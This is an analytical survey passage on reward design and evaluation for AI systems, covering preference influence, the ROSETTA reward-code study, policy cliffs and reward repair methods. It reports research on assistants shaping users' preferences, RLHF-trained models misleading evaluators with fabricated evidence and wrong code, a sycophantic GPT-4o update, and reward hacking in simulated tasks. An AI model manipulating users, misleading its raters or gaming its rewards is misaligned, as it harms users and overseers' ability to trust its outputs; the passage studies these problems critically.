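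People's wishes also change. A user may see the ball 0.20 metres to the right and realise that they wanted it further away. Their low rating then counts against a policy that did exactly what they wanted when they asked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers the more serious case in which the system itself causes the change. In its example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries achieves this better than encouraging good habits, so Alice ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

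Carroll and colleagues model a person as having a different reward function in each state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In one example, Bob values being shown conspiracy theories at −100 at first, but the first showing makes him a believer who values each further one at +100. If each showing is scored by Bob's valuation at the time, the total first becomes positive at the third showing, when it reaches +100. If only his final valuation counts, the total is positive after one showing. Satisfaction measured at the end is closest to this final valuation.

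If an assistant instead uses the person's initial preferences, it will push a man who wants above all to be a poet, but who would hate the life, into that life and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose valuation should count. One uses the preferences the person would have developed without the system, and another permits only policies that are at least as good as inaction under every valuation. Each rule either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that inaction may be the only policy it allows.

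Whether this undermines satisfaction as a measure depends on how the ratings are used. If an evaluator asks a user once, after training, whether the ball is in a good place, the rating creates no incentive to change the user's mind. But training on ratings, or using them to choose between many policies, can favour behaviour that changes people's minds.

### Approval without correctness

A rating can also go up because the output has become more convincing. For a time, the best-known experimental evidence for this came from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train a language model to score highly on it. Wen and colleagues asked whether this training makes a model better at persuading people that it is right without making it right more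 often, an effect they called "unintended sophistry".

One task was to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice. The other was to write programs. For the stories, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers and one to judgements of arguments about these stories. For the programs, the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest of its tests, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. After training, 35 people judged the answers, with access to the story and three minutes per answer, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. The researchers could check these judgements against the correct answers and a full set of tests.

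| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

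Later work cast serious doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories off so early that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward models received none of the story text. Because the language model could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not assess correctness, training could reward little besides persuasive argument.

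Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, but it may not be the only cause of the original pattern. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators also lack the time to check everything, though their paper did not mention this.

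The critique covers only one of the three settings, and it did not repeat the study with human judges. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but nobody has rerun that experiment with the fault corrected. So the 2024 figures are poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models. They fit the narrower claim that training can favour persuasion when the reward is calculated without access to the facts.

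Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that optimising for users' feedback has had this effect in real products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a related case, in which OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. The assumption that ratings follow quality is safest when the rater can check the result. A user can see at a glance where a ball stopped, but cannot check a long story in three minutes.

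### Must the reward be aligned, or only the policy?

Only the policy acts in the world, so a reward that misranks two kinds of crash does no harm if the trained policy never crashes. Requiring rewards to be strictly aligned would rule out some useful ones. Singh and colleagues' thirst penalty helped the agent, but it lowers the reward's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient because it ranks some histories above others that the designer values equally.

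Xu (2025) points out in *The Policy Cliff* that the policy matters even more for language models. In Go, the moves are a means to winning, but people read and use a language model's output directly, so the behaviour is the product. The paper is about how unreliable the step from reward to policy can be, and Xu does not conclude from this comparison that the reward can be wrong.

One reason to check the reward itself is that judging it by its rollouts requires a full training run, as Muslimani and colleagues note. They add that a designer who keeps adjusting the reward until the rollouts look good may fit it to one algorithm and one environment. Judging by rollouts also assumes that evaluation happens after training. When an agent learns during deployment, its behaviour along the way matters too, and two rewards with the same optimal policy can rank that intermediate behaviour differently.

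Xu's analysis adds another reason. Let $Q_R^{*}$ be the best return achievable from each state and action under reward *R*. If two rewards differ by at most ε in any situation, these values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, changing the reward by 0.001 shifts the values by at most 0.1. But if two actions are almost equally good, even a tiny change in the reward can change which one is better and produce completely different behaviour.

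Suppose a user wants the ball to stop 0.20 metres to the right of the target's centre, and a language model writes a reward that specifies the distance but not the direction. Every point on a circle around the target then earns the same reward. The trained policy happens to put the ball on the right, so the user is satisfied and regret is low. An engineer then adds a tiny penalty for moving the arm. If the left side is slightly easier to reach, the best policy now puts the ball on the left. Videos of the first policy would not have revealed the fault, but a reader could have found it by comparing the code with the request.

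The same instability limits how well someone can check a reward function by reading it, because an error that looks negligible can change the behaviour completely. It also lets a designer add a small term to break a tie in favour of the behaviour they want. Xu proves that adding a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices removes these abrupt changes, with some loss of performance.

Someone who will use one fixed policy under the conditions in which they tested it can therefore accept a strange reward. The reward matters more to anyone who will train with it again, whether with a different algorithm, for longer or in a new environment. The same is true for systems that change a robot's behaviour request by request, because each edit starts from the previous reward. The reward with the missing direction would still have that fault at the next request, even if the user liked the first video.

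## An experiment that scored optimisability and alignment separately

Srivastava and colleagues built ROSETTA, a system that turns a person's everyday remarks into reward code for training a robot. After each round of training, the person watches the results and asks for another change. The researchers scored optimisability, semantic match and satisfaction separately, so their data show how often a reward scores well on one measure and badly on another.

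The study appeared as a workshop paper and as a paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the abstract, which is the same for both, Srivastava and colleagues report an average success rate of 87% and human satisfaction of 86% across 116 requests.

### From a remark to a reward function

ROSETTA has three modules, each a series of prompts to a language model. The grounding module uses GPT-4o to work out what the person meant. It turns images and object positions from the last rollout into a written description, then uses this to rewrite the request in standard language. For example, one annotator said "no, get it to the center". The prior reward already had the centre as its goal, so the "no" was a complaint about the robot's performance, and the goal had to stay the same. An earlier request, "can it start further back?", also still applied. The module therefore rewrote the request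 to say that the robot should push the ball to the centre of the target, which it had failed to do, while still starting further back.

The staging module, which also uses GPT-4o, turns the rewritten request into a plan. Each stage rewards one outcome, such as getting an object to a position. For "nestle the ball into the bin", one stage rewards placing the ball in the bin's corner, with a tight threshold. According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, writing rewards as programs moves much of the difficulty into splitting up the task (which the staging module does here), choosing what to measure and getting reliable information about the environment.

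The coding module uses o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to turn the plan into code. Its prompt includes a checklist of advice about geometry, dense rewards and when each stage should start to count. In follow-up prompts, the model checks the code against this advice one topic at a time, and each revision produces another variant of the reward. Because different advice matters for different requests, Srivastava and colleagues trained up to three variants for each run of the pipeline.

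They kept the policy with the highest success rate from each variant's training run, or the one with the highest average reward if the success rate was zero throughout. The person who had made the request then watched videos of these policies and chose a favourite, whose reward function became the prior reward for the next request.

### The requests and the people who made them

The 116 requests came in 35 sequences, across five environments that simulate a robot arm. In the two environments with short-horizon tasks, the policy controls the arm's movements directly, to push a ball towards a target or put one in a bin. Together, these environments had 20 sequences of four requests, or 80 requests. In the three with long-horizon tasks, the policy chooses among ready-made skills (picking up, placing and pushing) to arrange cubes or put objects into bins and a drawer. Together, these had 15 sequences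 of two or three requests, or 36 requests.

Five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork made the requests. They watched videos of two to six seconds and were told to speak as they would to a personal robot assistant. Their requests included "give it a quarter-turn" and "go slower, that's stressful to watch". The same person made all the requests in a sequence, which Srivastava and colleagues describe as a test of whether the system can follow one individual's tastes.

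### Three kinds of score

The simulator scored optimisability by running the trained policies and applying the success check. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this score alone cannot show alignment, since the goal in the reward may not match the request. They still wanted the score because it helps explain failures and can show whether a good result was accidental.

The annotators who made the requests also rated their own satisfaction. They first said whether they were more satisfied with the new video than with the previous one, then rated how much more or less satisfied they were on a five-point scale. The researchers converted this rating to a score from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Both questions are about change, so an annotator could answer yes to the first if the robot had only improved from terrible to poor.

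Roboticists rated semantic match by reading the request, the rewritten request, the plan and the code. They scored how well each step followed from the one before on a seven-point scale, so that a mistake in the grounding would not also count against the code. The researchers multiplied the three ratings to get a "cascading score". They told the roboticists not to worry about whether the reward would work in training. Srivastava and colleagues scored the text itself because satisfaction ratings are noisy, a video shows a policy imperfectly, and small quirks of training can spoil a robot's behaviour even when its reward has the right goal.

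| Measure | Supplied by | Short tasks (80 requests) | Long tasks (36 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the best policy, on average | Simulator, with the generated check | 89.2% | 82.2% |
| Requests with a policy above 50% success | Simulator, with the generated check | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| Semantic match: grounding | Roboticists | 95.7% | 80.0% |
| Semantic match: staging | Roboticists | 87.3% | 90.0% |
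| Semantic match: coding | Roboticists | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| Semantic match: cascading | Roboticists | 78.1% | 78.6% |
| Requests that left the annotator more satisfied | Annotators | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Satisfaction score (50 is neutral) | Annotators | 76.4 | 92.4 |

The abstract's 87% is the average success rate and its 86% is the average share of satisfied annotators, both weighted by the number of requests. The same calculation gives an overall satisfaction score of 81.4, slightly higher than the 79.0 given in the paper.

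The cascading scores should be read with more caution. Multiplying the three average ratings gives about 71% for short tasks and 60% for long ones, well below the reported 78.1% and 78.6%. Some of the gap may arise because an average of products can differ from a product of averages, but the cascading score also leaves out requests that the roboticists found difficult to interpret. A language model is likely to struggle with the same requests, so excluding them probably makes the semantic match look better than it was.

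### Where the scores disagreed

The short tasks had higher success rates, but annotators gave the long tasks better ratings. This may be partly because the long tasks used ready-made skills for the arm's basic movements, and annotators could ask only for changes in position. In the short tasks, the policy had to learn the movements, which could be jittery. The share of satisfied annotators differed by only four percentage points, or one or two of 36 requests. The 16-point difference in satisfaction score is harder to dismiss.

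The success rate and the satisfaction figures can also describe different policies. The table gives the success rate of the most successful policy for each request, but annotators rated the policy they had chosen. Only 66% of the chosen policies had the highest success rate available, and 73% had a success rate of at least 50%. For about 90% of requests, at least one policy exceeded 50%. If these figures cover the same requests, then for about one in six requests the annotator chose a policy with a success rate below 50% when one above 50% was available.

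Requests for a specific position, such as the right edge of the left bin, had an average success rate of 60% but a satisfaction score of 92%. A generated check can fail a rollout for an error of a centimetre or two that a person would not notice in a short video. For requests that depended on context, such as "other one actually", the two figures were much closer, at 73% and 76%.

The measures also diverged within sequences. Between the third and fourth requests, the average success rate fell from 94.4% to 78.1%, while the share of annotators who were more satisfied rose from 80.0% to 89.5%. This breakdown probably covers only the 20 short sequences, because its averages over all four steps are close to the short-task figures for both measures. The rise in satisfaction would then come from about two requests, which is weak evidence of a trend. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the decline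 in later steps partly to annotators who persisted with a difficult request and partly to errors carried over from earlier rewards.

They also ran policies from simulation on a real arm, in four sequences of two requests each about stacking and arranging cubes. The success rate averaged 72.5% after the first request and 80.0% after the second.

### Eureka and Text2Reward

The study compared ROSETTA with Eureka and Text2Reward, another system that has a language model turn a task description into reward code. Both baselines normally use several rounds of feedback to improve a reward for one fixed goal. To test immediate adaptation, the researchers gave each method a single round, starting from the simulator's original reward. The results are therefore little evidence of how well Eureka's full search performs.

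The researchers sorted requests into overlapping types. A corrective request asks the robot to do the same task better, and a preferential request adds to the task or changes it. Goal-related requests affect the definition of success, while behavioural requests affect other aspects of what the robot does. ROSETTA beat both baselines on optimisability and satisfaction for every type except corrective requests. The paper reports that ROSETTA's overall advantage in satisfaction was 33%. The researchers' project page says that about 80% of requests changed the task and 25% were corrective. It also says that the baselines did as well as ROSETTA or better on corrective requests.

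This comparison may not test optimisability fairly. Eureka and Text2Reward are prompted for a new reward function but not for a new success check, and Srivastava and colleagues describe both systems as unable to change the task's requirements. If the check still tests for the old goal, even a perfect reward for the new goal gets a low success rate.

The check may also have affected the satisfaction ratings, though they do not depend on it directly. The researchers used the same training pipeline for every method, and it kept the policy with the highest success rate. When the check is outdated, this rule favours whichever policy from the training run still does the old task best, and the annotator never sees the others. The baselines' low satisfaction ratings on requests that changed the task could therefore be due partly to this rule and partly to the reward code.

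The comparison also used 30 requests that the researchers call difficult. If unusual wording or missing context made them difficult, they were the kind of request the grounding module is meant to handle.

### Removing the grounding module

To find out what each part of ROSETTA contributed, Srivastava and colleagues also tested versions with one part removed. Removing the staging module lowered the satisfaction score by 22.2% overall. Without the follow-up prompts, the system matched the full version only on corrective requests, where the researchers found the prompts more distracting than helpful.

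The version without grounding passed the person's original words straight to the staging module. Its optimisability appeared better than the full system's, but its alignment was worse for every type of request except corrective ones. On requests that depended on context, the satisfaction score fell from 80% to 68%, and the share of requests that left the annotator more satisfied fell from 84.6% to 70%. The researchers think this happened because the later modules often ignored an unclear request and returned the prior reward almost unchanged.

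An engineer who looked only at success rates would have concluded that the grounding module was useless or even harmful, and might have removed it. The annotators' ratings support keeping it. Corrective requests help check the explanation because they don't change the goal, so a system that keeps the old goal is doing the right thing. On these requests, the version without grounding matched the full system's alignment.

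The sizes of these differences are uncertain. The figures of 84.6% and 70% could come from as few as 13 requests (11 of 13) and 10 requests (7 of 10), and Srivastava and colleagues mention only 30 extra requests for comparisons of this kind. The direction of the differences is better supported, because the researchers also looked at the rewards and found that they still contained the old goal.

### Individual requests

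High success with low satisfaction typically came from a barely edited reward of this kind. Srivastava and colleagues call this pattern common but give no scores for a particular request. The closest example is the user who rejected policies with high success rates in favour of a gentle push towards the bin.

On one request, the policy had a success rate of 0.6 but a satisfaction score of 100. The annotator asked the robot to push the green cube next to the "pink" cube and then drop the red cube on top of the two. The scene had no pink cube, and the grounding module correctly matched "pink" to the purple one. In the video, the robot did everything the annotator had asked. The reward and the policy's best behaviour matched the request, but the rating did not reflect the roughly four in ten rollouts that fail the check.

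In another sequence, both scores were zero. The prior reward, for putting an apple and a soup can in a drawer, mistakenly placed the gripper's target 0.1 metres above the centre of the apple. The robot had learned the task anyway, which Srivastava and colleagues attribute to a correct success check and some luck. The language model copied the mistake into the next reward, and this time the robot repeatedly tried to pick up the apple without lowering its gripper far enough. A comment in the code described the offset as a way to approach the apple from above, so even a careful reader might have accepted it.

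In one sequence, the annotator watched the robot roll a ball in a big circle and suggested that it use its gripper "to just rotate the ball". The grounding module kept the old goal and misinterpreted this as an instruction to rotate the ball directly towards the goal position. The new policy got a neutral satisfaction score of 50. The annotator then said explicitly that the robot should stop pushing the ball to the goal and spin it in place, and the next policy scored 100.

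The ratings in this sequence also reflect more than whether the robot did as asked. The annotator gave the big circle a satisfaction score of 75 and praised the robot's effort, despite describing the task as incomplete. Such generosity raises satisfaction scores even when alignment hasn't improved.

### How the design could shift the scores

The generated success check can raise the success rate if it is more lenient than the person, or lower it if it is stricter. It may be too lenient because the paper's charts are labelled "best success once", which suggests that a rollout counts as a success if it passes the check at any moment. A ball that rolls across the goal and off the table would then count too.

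Lucky evaluations within each training run also raise the success rate, as does taking the best variant for each request. Suppose each of three variants has an independent 50% chance of reaching a success rate of 90%, and otherwise stays at 10%. The average variant then succeeds 50% of the time, but the best of the three averages 80%. The best variant's success rate fairly describes what the system can offer a user who wants the most successful policy, but it overstates how easy a typical generated reward is to optimise.

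Selecting policies by success rate can also lower satisfaction. If the check is wrong, the policy that passes it most often may match the request less well than an earlier policy from the same training run. In the gentle-push example, every evaluation scored zero, so the researchers selected by average reward instead, which is how the annotator's favourite became one of the options. If some rollouts in that run had passed the check, the rule would have kept the policy that passed most often, even if it pushed less gently.

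Annotators chose the policy that they then rated, which raises satisfaction in a similar way. If each of three independent policies has a 48% chance of being an improvement, the chance that at least one is an improvement is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86%. The reported 86% is therefore compatible with a much lower rate for a single policy. The true effect is probably smaller, because variants of one reward share most of their code and tend to succeed or fail together. People may also rate a policy more favourably because they have just chosen it. A real user could also choose between videos, so the figure is informative about the whole system, but less so about any one reward function.

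The limits on what annotators could ask for probably raised both scores. Annotators could word their requests freely, but the researchers discouraged several kinds of content. They asked annotators not to request the release of an object in the short tasks. They also ruled out requests that depend on what happened earlier in a rollout, since the reward function had little or no record of it. For example, when the request was to pause 2 centimetres above the ball and then continue down, the most successful policies paused there and never moved again. The researchers also told annotators to accept some jitter and to avoid asking for several goals at once.

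In one sequence that broke the rule about releasing objects, the annotator asked the robot to release the ball after placing it, but the robot lifted the ball above the bin and held on to it. A request to put the ball in the corner of the bin had the same result. The annotator then wrote that releasing the ball from above was not going to work, and asked the robot to put it straight down into the corner. The robot moved the ball to the corner. By then the annotator had stopped asking for the kind of release that the robot had failed to learn. The researchers present this as a recovery, but a rating of the last video would measure satisfaction with an easier request.

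## Why a small edit to an old reward can score high

Without its grounding module, ROSETTA had higher success rates but satisfied users less, because it often returned the previous reward almost unchanged. The same can happen in any system that edits a working reward and also writes the success check.

### How the old behaviour passes

Suppose the ball robot reliably pushes the ball to the centre of the target, and its user says, "Scooch it over a touch." The request gives no direction or distance, and "it" could mean the ball or the target, so whoever writes the new reward has to guess what to change.

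A language model that edits rewards often has the old reward in its prompt. ROSETTA's prompts include the environment's code, which contains the prior reward, because the code helps the model connect everyday words to objects and variables. Given a working program and an unclear sentence, the model can easily return the same program with a reworded comment or a weak extra term. The result runs without errors, so the training pipeline would not reject it.

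The barely edited reward then has an advantage in training. The learning algorithm has already reached the old goal in this environment, so it can probably do so again. There is no such evidence for a new goal, which may require the robot to push from an angle it has never used or stop the ball where it tends to keep rolling.

The success check usually stays the same too. If the model leaves the goal at the centre of the target, its check still tests whether the ball is near the centre, so the robot passes by pushing the ball there as before. Srivastava and colleagues call this a semantic hallucination, meaning that the code produces the behaviour its check tests for, but the check doesn't match the request.

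The old reward limits how high the score can be. If the robot never learned its first task and the user complains, leaving the reward unchanged will probably produce a low success rate again.

### Choosing between candidates by success rate

Many systems generate several candidate rewards and keep the best. If they choose by highest success rate, and each candidate comes with its own success check, this step favours candidates that ignored the request.

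Take some invented numbers. Each candidate has a 20% chance of ignoring the request, independently of the others. Those that ignore it keep the old goal and score 95%. The rest encode the new goal, which is harder to learn, and score at most 80%. The system then picks a candidate that ignored the request whenever there is one, and with *n* candidates the probability of this is

$$1 - 0.8^{\,n}$$

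That is 20% for a single candidate, 49% for three and 97% for 16. Generating more candidates raises the reported success rate but makes the chosen reward worse.

The same pressure applies to partial edits. If one candidate moves the goal 5 centimetres and another moves it the full 20, the smaller move is likely to score higher as long as difficulty increases with distance from the old task. But if the user asks for something easier than the original task, the faithful candidate can score higher.

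How much this matters depends on who or what chooses between the candidates. Eureka also picks from 16 candidates, but it scores them all with a separate fitness function, so an unchanged reward gains nothing if that function measures the new goal. In ROSETTA, the user makes the final choice between variants and can reject a policy that doesn't do what they asked if another variant does. But variants from the same run share one plan, and if that plan doesn't reflect the request, the user may have nothing better to choose. The risk is greatest in a fully automatic system where nobody watches the videos.

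### How much the old policy can lose

A short calculation shows why the old behaviour remains a good solution after a small edit. Let $J_{old}(\pi)$ and $J_{new}(\pi)$ be the average returns of policy π under the prior reward and the edited one. Suppose the edit changes the return of every policy by at most *e*. Let $\pi_{old}$ be the best policy for the prior reward and $\pi_{new}$ the best for the edited one. Then

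$$J_{new}(\pi_{old}) \;\ge\; J_{old}(\pi_{old}) - e \;\ge\; J_{old}(\pi_{new}) - e \;\ge\; J_{new}(\pi_{new}) - 2e$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the edit, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher return than $\pi_{old}$ under the prior reward. The old policy is therefore within 2*e* of the best return under the new reward. Training rarely finds the best policy, but if the old policy was within δ of the best return under the prior reward, it is within 2*e* + δ of the best under the new one.

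An engineer can often find an upper limit for *e* from the code. If the edit changes the reward at each step by at most ε, it changes the return by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when the discount factor γ is 0.99. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is about 63ε.

This can overstate the effect, which depends on how unevenly the edit shifts returns across policies. Potential-based shaping, for example, can change returns a lot while leaving the old policy just as good relative to other policies.

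Now suppose the user asks for the ball to go one target's width to the right. The prior reward gives 1 − tanh(5*d*) per step, where *d* is the ball's distance from the target's centre. The language model keeps this term and adds a bonus of 0.001 × tanh(5*x*), where *x* is how far the ball is to the right of the centre. The bonus favours the requested direction but never exceeds 0.001 per step, so over 100 steps *e* is at most 0.063. Ignoring the time the ball takes to arrive, a policy that keeps the ball at the centre gets a return of about 63, which is within 0.13 of the best possible. That policy is in fact optimal, because moving the ball to the right lowers the distance term by a thousand times as much as it raises the bonus.

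Suppose the user would accept the ball anywhere within 5 centimetres of the point 0.20 metres to the right. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Reward | Goal | Passes its own check | Passes the requester's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior reward plus tiny bonus | Centre of the target | 95% | 0% |
| Reward with the goal moved | 0.20 m to the right | 70% | 70% |

The carried-over check passes when the ball's centre is within 0.10 metres of the target's centre. The user's check requires the ball to be at least 0.15 metres to the right, so no rollout can pass both. A 95% success rate on the carried-over check therefore means that at most 5% of rollouts can satisfy the user, and a higher rate would lower that limit. In the table, the other 5% stop short of the target.

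The bound also shows how large an edit must be when the old policy does badly under the new reward. Under a reward with the goal moved 0.20 metres, a ball left at the centre earns 0.24 per step, or about 15 over the run, compared with 63 for a ball at the new goal, so the old policy falls short by 48. Because this shortfall can't exceed 2*e*, the edit must change the return of at least one policy by 24 or more. The tiny bonus changes no return by more than 0.063, which is nearly 400 times too little. Provided both rewards use the same scale, a negligible edit can't be faithful to a new request that the old behaviour serves badly.

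### The policy cliff

The bound limits how much return the old policy can lose, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the old policy again. Suppose the robot has to push the ball around a cup. Passing on the left gives a return of 40.00 and passing on the right gives 39.99. An edit that adds 0.02 for passing on the right raises that route's return to 40.01, so the best policy now passes on the right. The old policy is only 0.01 short of the best return, well within the bound of 0.04, but the robot's behaviour has visibly changed.

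Xu calls this kind of jump a policy cliff. If every situation has exactly one best action, and still does under all slightly different rewards, then small changes in reward lead to small changes in the best policy.

Xu proves by construction that a tie is enough for a jump. Given two tied actions, Xu raises the value of the second by ε and leaves the first unchanged. In the Bellman equation, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow. Working backwards through this equation gives a reward function that produces exactly the new values. The new reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)ε, yet the second action is now the only best one, however small ε is. Choosing at random between the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump, because the second action's probability still goes from 50% to 100%.

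Clear differences in value provide protection. Suppose the best action in every situation beats the runner-up by at least Δ. An edit of at most ε per step moves each value by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the best action stays the same if

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} < \Delta$$

With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1, any edit below 0.005 per step is safe. A robot arm that can move in any direction has no such gap, because there is always another action almost identical to the best one. The missing gap is usually harmless, since the two actions lead to nearly the same behaviour. A small edit is dangerous when very different actions have nearly equal values, such as the two routes around the cup.

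The usual form of the randomness bonus removes these jumps by making the policy pick each action with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/α), where *Q* is the action's value and α sets the strength of the bonus. If α is 0.1 and one of two actions is better by 0.01, the policy picks the better one 52.5% of the time, whereas without the bonus it would always pick it. Srivastava and colleagues trained their long-horizon policies with soft actor-critic, which includes such a bonus, so those policies may respond more gradually to small edits.

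Because of the cliff, the robot's behaviour can change completely while the success rate stays at 95%. A success check that tests only where the ball ends up passes both routes around the cup. The cliff also means that a small edit doesn't prove the system failed to act on the request. If the user asked the robot to go around the other side, an edit worth 0.02 does everything they wanted.

The number of changed lines is an even worse guide. ROSETTA's code for moving the ball to the right is two short statements. For the complaint "Way too fast. Let's slow it down", the code subtracts 0.5 from the reward at every step where the speed exceeds 0.02, which can reduce a policy's return by 32 over 100 steps. But a language model could rewrite a whole file and add several shaping terms without changing the best policy.

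### Repairing a reward that is mostly right

One reason to keep an edit small is that a reward that works contains a lot of information about the task, and replacing all of it to fix one fault can create new ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduced Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), a method that makes only the corrections that human comparisons show are needed.

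PBRR starts with a proxy reward that a person has written and adds a learned correction *g*:

$$\hat{r}(s, a, s') = \hat{r}_{proxy}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* the action and *s′* the next state. In each round, the system trains a policy on the current reward, then compares its rollouts with those of a reference policy, which might come from a few demonstrations or simple rules. The reference policy can be a poor one, as long as it differs enough from the trained policy to reveal the proxy's mistakes.

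The system fits *g* to all the comparisons collected so far by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{pref} + \lambda_1 \, \text{mean}_{agree}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \, \text{mean}_{disagree}\left[g(\tau_{preferred})^2\right]$$

The first term is the standard loss for learning from comparisons, and it is large when the corrected reward ranks pairs differently from the person. The second penalises any correction to either rollout in pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. The third penalises corrections to the preferred rollout in pairs that the proxy ranked incorrectly. This steers the method towards lowering the reward of the other rollout instead of raising that of the preferred one, on the assumption that most faulty rewards score something undesirable too highly. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as comparisons accumulate, so the data can eventually outweigh this assumption.

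The quantity *g*(τ) is the total discounted correction over a rollout, which equals the edit's change to that rollout's return. The two penalties therefore keep *e* small wherever the comparisons don't justify a larger change.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks whose proxy rewards were known to produce bad policies.

| Task | Fault in the proxy reward | Behaviour it produced | Comparisons per round |
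|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Controlling cars on a motorway | Rewards average speed | Cars block the on-ramp so that others can't join | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Also pays for a sprinkler that makes tomatoes look watered | The agent stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

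After two rounds of corrections, PBRR beat every alternative on three of the tasks, and on the traffic task it matched a method that learns a reward from scratch. By the end, it had matched or beaten all the alternatives on every task. Removing the two penalties lowered performance and made it less stable. In the tomato world, the reference policy watered only three tomatoes, and the standard loss raised the reward for visiting the same places as that policy. The agent then went only to those places and never explored the rest of the grid.

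These results show that a small correction can fix a reward whose best policy is very poor. They are less informative about how much work a person would have to do, because the comparisons came from a simulated judge that used the true reward. Two rounds on the pandemic task required 12,482 comparisons.

The penalties can also leave faults in place. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe an agent that makes a single choice among four states. The proxy ranks state 1 highest and state 4 second, and the reference policy always goes to state 3. One comparison shows that state 3 is better than state 1, so the method lowers the reward for state 1 and the agent moves to state 4. This solves the problem if state 4 is the best state. But if state 2 is better, the agent never visits it, because the next comparison correctly ranks state 4 above state 3, the reward already ranks them that way, and the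 method makes no further correction.

How well the repair works also depends on what the proxy already contains. When the researchers replaced the tomato world's proxy with a randomly initialised neural network, PBRR no longer reached near-optimal performance. They suggest learning from scratch in such cases.

### Adding a learned reward to a rough guess

*Residual Reward Models* takes a similar approach to robot tasks. Its starting reward $r^0$ can be a hand-written guess, code from a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations. The method leaves this reward fixed and adds a residual *r′*, which it learns from comparisons:

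$$\hat{r}(s, a) = r^0(s, a) + r'(s, a, r^0(s, a))$$

The residual is between −1 and 1 at each step, and the method scales down starting rewards that vary too widely for the residual to correct. Edits can still be large, because with γ = 0.99, a change of 1 per step can alter a return by 100. The starting reward guides early learning, but later comparisons can outweigh it.

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs per task. When the task was to unlock a door or press a button, policies trained on the starting reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time. With the residual, they reached 100%. Some of these starting rewards only encouraged the robot to bring its hand to the object. The success check came from the benchmark, so these scores measure progress on the intended task.

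The starting reward also protected against mistakes in the comparisons. The table shows success rates on the button task when a simulated judge chose the wrong rollout in a fixed share of comparisons.

| Reward | 10% of comparisons wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons alone | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written guess plus residual | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Language model's code plus residual | 91.3% | 48.7% |
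| Reward from demonstrations plus residual | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The researchers also transferred policies from simulation to a real robot arm. On a task that involved picking up a cube and taking it to a goal, a policy trained for 600,000 steps with the residual method succeeded in 85% of trials. The baseline, which learned its reward from comparisons alone, never succeeded. On a pushing task, the residual method succeeded in 70% of trials and the baseline in 50%, but after 800,000 steps the rates were 95% and 90%. A good starting reward may therefore save a lot of training time without making much difference to the final result.

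In another test, five volunteers made the comparisons for a window-opening task. With only 400 comparisons, the residual method learned faster and succeeded more often than the baseline. But the volunteers could see each clip's total reward, so their choices may not reflect what people would prefer without this hint.

### A starting reward for standing still

The walking reward that GPT-5 wrote for the same study shows how a starting reward can hinder learning. It added three terms: up to 1.0 for walking at the right speed, 0.5 for staying upright and 0.5 for keeping the body at the right height. A robot that stood still in the correct posture so earned about half the maximum. The benchmark's own reward multiplies posture by a factor that depends on speed, so standing still earns only a sixth of the maximum.

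The speed term also gave almost no guidance at first, because speeding up from 0 to 0.25 metres per second raised it by only about 0.01. The two posture terms therefore dominated early training. On the walking tasks, this starting reward led to slower learning than a simple penalty for not being upright, although language-written rewards worked best on the manipulation tasks that used object positions.

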